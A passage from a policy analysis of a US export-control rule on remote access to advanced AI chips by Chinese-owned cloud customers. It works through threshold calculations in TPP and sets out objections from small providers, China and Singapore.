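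This doesn't quite prove who owns the third company, but it may not need to. Morrison Foerster describes the rule as covering computing power provided "to or for" a company with a Chinese parent, so chips that a nominally independent business uses on a Chinese group's behalf probably count anyway. The second group would then have 600 chips, which is still below the threshold if BIS adds up only customers with the same parent. On the site-wide reading, the operator passed the threshold on the day the third customer received its chips.

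Whether the operator broke the law also depends on what it knew that day. The October holidays can't show what it knew in June. If the Hong Kong account had already appeared on the second customer's invoices, and the signed application listed it as the third customer's payer, BIS could argue that the operator had ignored the obvious. An operator that discovers the link only in November should stop adding capacity at once and get legal advice on the rest. Removing 143 H100s would bring the site back under the threshold:

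757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824 TPP

It would not undo a violation that had already happened.

### Objections from providers, China and Singapore

The most obvious objection is that smaller providers can't afford this work. i2Coalition, whose members are mostly small and medium-sized internet businesses, submitted *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) on the earlier proposal to identify foreign cloud customers. Companies of that size seldom employ anyone who can read Chinese corporate filings, and commercial ownership databases are expensive.

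For many of them the threshold is an answer. A provider with 700 H100s in total and no linked sites can't exceed it:

700 × 15,832 = 11,082,400 TPP

That answer doesn't work for a somewhat larger provider if BIS adds together the chips rented by all covered customers at a site. If a provider had 2,000 H100s and 400 customers renting five each, 160 Chinese-owned customers would rent 800 chips between them and put the provider over the threshold. To rule that out, the provider would need to know the parent companies of hundreds of small customers. If BIS counted each corporate group separately, the provider could concentrate on the few customers large enough to matter. A clear rule on how to add up customers' chips would therefore help small providers more than another list of warning signs.

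Others object that the headquarters test splits the market, because some operators will find it simpler to refuse Chinese-owned customers than to set aside separate computing power for them. A lawful Singapore business could lose its supplier because of a shareholder in Hangzhou, and Chinese groups would have more reason to buy Chinese chips. The exemption for recommender systems and the possibility of a licence soften the rule, but neither helps a customer whose provider is unwilling to do the paperwork.

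American policy also looks inconsistent to the customer. Kenyon reports that Chinese companies were approved to buy nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and AMD between December 2025 and May 2026. A Chinese group may therefore be allowed to own chips in China while its subsidiary is refused permission to rent chips in Malaysia. BIS can reply that it approves particular chips for particular buyers, and that unrestricted renting would let anyone avoid that review.

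China objected to ownership tests well before the remote access rule. In September 2025 its commerce ministry condemned the Affiliates Rule as an abuse of export controls. The following month the ministry announced controls on rare earths, metals that electronics makers depend on, with a 50 per cent ownership test of its own. Both governments suspended their measures after Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October. Beijing's use of the same kind of test weakens its complaint in principle. It also shows that governments can use ownership rules as leverage in negotiations, which makes it hard for a provider to plan a five-year lease around such a rule.

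Singapore has tried to cooperate without enforcing American law. AsiaOne reports that the country doesn't enforce "unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". After the Megaspeed listing, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore did not want companies to use it as a "conduit" around America's controls, according to Bot Mutiny. Singapore is under considerable pressure because Commerce has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and Stan reports that the department may respond with import restrictions or new licence rules.

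Singapore may be able to act under its own fraud law. A company that lies to a server supplier about who will use the chips may be committing a crime there, even though renting those chips to a Chinese group is not a crime. Investigators could then obtain the ownership filings that the public can't see, and American officials could ask them to share the results. Singapore's police are already investigating four people charged with chip fraud in an unrelated case.
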